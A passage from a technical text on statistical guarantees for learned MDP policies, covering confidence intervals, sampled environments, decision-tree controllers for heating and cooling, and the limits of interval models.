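The true probability lies within $\delta$ of the estimate with probability at least $1 - \gamma$. To extend this confidence to a whole model with $n$ unknown transitions, *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) divides the permitted error rate among them, using $\gamma/n$ for each. The formula printed in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) instead divides the margin $\delta$ by the number of transitions, which would make the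 intervals narrower as the number of unknowns grows, when they should widen.

Suppose a model has 100 unknown transitions, and we want to know each probability to within 0.001, with 99% confidence in all of them together. Each transition then gets an error rate of $0.01/100 = 0.0001$, and the number of samples needed is

$$N = \frac{\ln(2/0.0001)}{2 \times 0.001^2} \approx 4.95 \text{ million}$$

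for every combination of state and action. At 50 steps per second, this would take over 27 hours for a single combination, even if the system did nothing else. The number of transitions has little effect on this figure. With only one unknown transition, the calculation would still require 2.65 million samples. The margin has a much larger effect, because halving it requires four times as many samples.

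Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary for rare events because it doesn't take their rarity into account. Schnitzer and colleagues use the *Wilson score interval*, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes. If the event happens in 0.2% of the samples, about 50,000 samples are enough to place its probability between 0.001 and 0.003 at the same confidence level. This is a hundredth of the previous number and takes about 17 minutes.

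The 99% confidence means that if many teams collected data and built a model in this way, at least 99% of their models would contain the true probabilities. In a result such as "with 99% confidence, the failure probability is at most 45%", the 45% is the bound on the policy's failure probability when it runs, while the 99% is the confidence that the data were not misleading. More data make the intervals narrower but leave the confidence level unchanged.

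Both papers assume that the possible transitions are known and only their probabilities have to be estimated. If a transition never occurs in the data and was not listed in advance, the model gives it probability zero.

Suilen and colleagues also propose a method that can stop at any time. It starts with very wide intervals, computes the policy with the best worst-case result, collects more data, updates the intervals and repeats. Each interval's strength represents the number of earlier samples it is based on. When new data contradict an interval, the method gives the old interval less weight, so later data can correct a wrong interval. These intervals adapt faster than Hoeffding's but lack the same guarantee of containing the true value.

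The method was tested 100 times on each of six small problems, including a betting game and aircraft collision avoidance. It was the first to find an optimal policy on all six. Methods that used a single estimate for each probability often predicted better results than their policies achieved. Policies based on intervals did at least as well as predicted, with some exceptions.

### When each day brings a different environment

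A single interval model describes one environment with unknown but fixed probabilities. But a delivery drone meets different wind on different days, and each day has its own probabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore sample many environments. In their experiments, they usually drew 600, training a policy on half and testing it on the other half. For each test environment, they learned an interval model from up to a million simulated runs and calculated the policy's worst-case performance.

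In Schnitzer and colleagues' drone example, the policy has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The interval models guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.71 in each of the 300 test environments. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all environments had a success probability below 0.71, 300 random ones would all avoid them with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.015$, so with 99% confidence at most about 1.5% of environments fall below 0.71. Schnitzer and colleagues' bound is higher, at 0.027, because they have to allow for some of the interval models being wrong.

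The complete guarantee contains three numbers:

| Number | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | The drone's minimum chance of success in an ordinary environment |
| 0.027 | The largest chance that a new environment gives a lower chance of success |
| 0.99 | The confidence that the data did not mislead the method |

The bounds were close to the actual values. The policy's actual success probability was 0.711 in the worst test environment, and fell below the guaranteed level in only 0.3% of 1,000 new environments. Users can get a higher performance guarantee by ignoring the few worst test environments, but this increases the risk that the policy will fall short of the guarantee in a new environment. Ignoring five raises the bound on this risk from 0.027 to 0.052, and ignoring ten raises it to 0.075.

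Schnitzer and colleagues did not use decision trees, but their theorems apply to any policy whose performance can be calculated on the interval models. A fixed tree meets this condition. The guarantee also requires new environments to come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so a guarantee based on data from 300 summer days would not cover a winter storm.

Sometimes the possible environments are known in advance, for example when a manufacturer sells a machine in many configurations. In *Policies Grow on Trees*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2024) look for a small number of policies that together cover a family of Markov decision processes. In one case, 246 policies were enough for 94 million models. The computation took less than 30 minutes, while a simpler method covered only 3.7% of the models in 24 hours.

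Unlike the trees discussed so far, a "policy tree" in this work records which policy works for which members of the family. The policies themselves need not be decision trees. Schnitzer and colleagues instead look for one policy that works in nearly every environment without information about which environment it is in. With several policies, someone has to identify the configuration before choosing one.

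### A tree that controls heating and cooling

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) combines an exact check and a statistical check of a decision-tree policy. The policy sets the target temperatures for a building's heating and cooling every 15 minutes, based on the room temperature, the weather and the number of people present.

The usual method learns a model of how the building warms and cools, tries out random plans on the model and follows the best one. An and colleagues found that this makes the controller erratic. For the same weather and time of day, it chose the lowest heating target, 15°C, and the highest, 22°C, each more than 10% of the time. They ran the random search repeatedly for each situation, recorded the most frequent choice and used CART to fit a decision tree to these choices. Each recorded choice took about half a second to compute. Covering all situations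 evenly would have taken about 444 hours, so they sampled situations close to those in the building's past records.

The tree has to pass three checks:

- If the room is too warm, the target must be below the room temperature.
- If the room is too cold, the target must be above the room temperature.
- If the room is comfortable, it must stay comfortable with at least a chosen probability.

The checks for rooms that are too warm or too cold concern only the tree's output, so they need no model of the building. Each check takes one comparison per leaf. Suppose the comfortable range ends at 23.5°C, and one leaf covers room temperatures from 22 to 26°C with a cooling target of 24°C. At 23.8°C the room is too warm, but the target is higher, so the cooling stays off. The leaf fails the check, and lowering its target to 23°C corrects it.

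These two checks guarantee that the tree gives the right instruction, but not that the room reaches the right temperature. If the cooling system is too weak for a hot afternoon, the room stays too warm even though the tree has passed both checks. The check for comfortable rooms covers future temperatures, but it estimates a probability from simulated runs, so its accuracy depends on how well the model predicts the building's behaviour.

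An and colleagues report that their method saves 68.4% more energy than the best previous one, improves comfort 14.8% more and uses about a thousandth of the computation. It uses less computation because it replaces a search at every step with a few comparisons.

### What the intervals leave out

Worst-case value iteration is fast because it treats the uncertainty in each state separately. In reality, the same unknown cause often affects many states. Suppose a robot has to cross two bridges in a steady wind. A west wind makes the first bridge more dangerous and the second one safer, and an east wind does the opposite. The robot falls from the first bridge with probability $q$ and from the second with probability $0.4 - q$, where $q$ is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3. The chance that it falls from either bridge is

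$$1 - (1 - q)(0.6 + q),$$

which is never more than 37%. An interval model records only that each bridge has a risk between 0.1 and 0.3. Its worst case combines a west wind on the first bridge with an east wind on the second, which gives $1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$. This error is on the safe side, since the model never makes a policy look safer than it is. But it can cause a good policy to fail the check.

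Keeping track of the shared cause removes this pessimism but makes the problem much harder in general. Schnitzer and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best policy that uses only the current state is NP-hard, even with only two possible environments that are both fully known. Checking an existing policy is easier in this case, because a model checker can examine the same tree in each environment. This no longer works when the shared cause can take infinitely many values, as the wind strength can.

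Intervals also cannot make up for a missing state variable, because the method assumes that all samples from one state and action have the same probabilities. Suppose a cart-pole's motor causes a failure with probability 0.0001 per step when it is cold and 0.0019 when it is hot, but the model does not include the motor's temperature. If half of the data come from each condition, the estimate is 0.001, which gives a failure probability of 18% over 200 steps. With a hot motor, the true figure is 32%. Collecting more of the same data narrows the interval around 0.001, and so rules out the true value for a hot motor with even greater confidence.

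The same assumption fails if the environment changes after the data collection. Suilen and colleagues tested such a change on a chain of 30 states, where the aim is to reach the end and a wrong move usually sends the system back to the start. Partway through learning, they swapped the probabilities of two actions, so that the best action became the worst. They left Hoeffding intervals out of this test because the intervals' guarantee no longer applies when the probabilities change.

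Their own method recovered and found the new best policy, provided they limited the strength of the old intervals. A lower limit made it adapt faster but also makes the intervals converge more slowly when the environment doesn't change. Even this method needs data from the changed environment before it can respond, and until then the policy's guarantee applies to the old environment.
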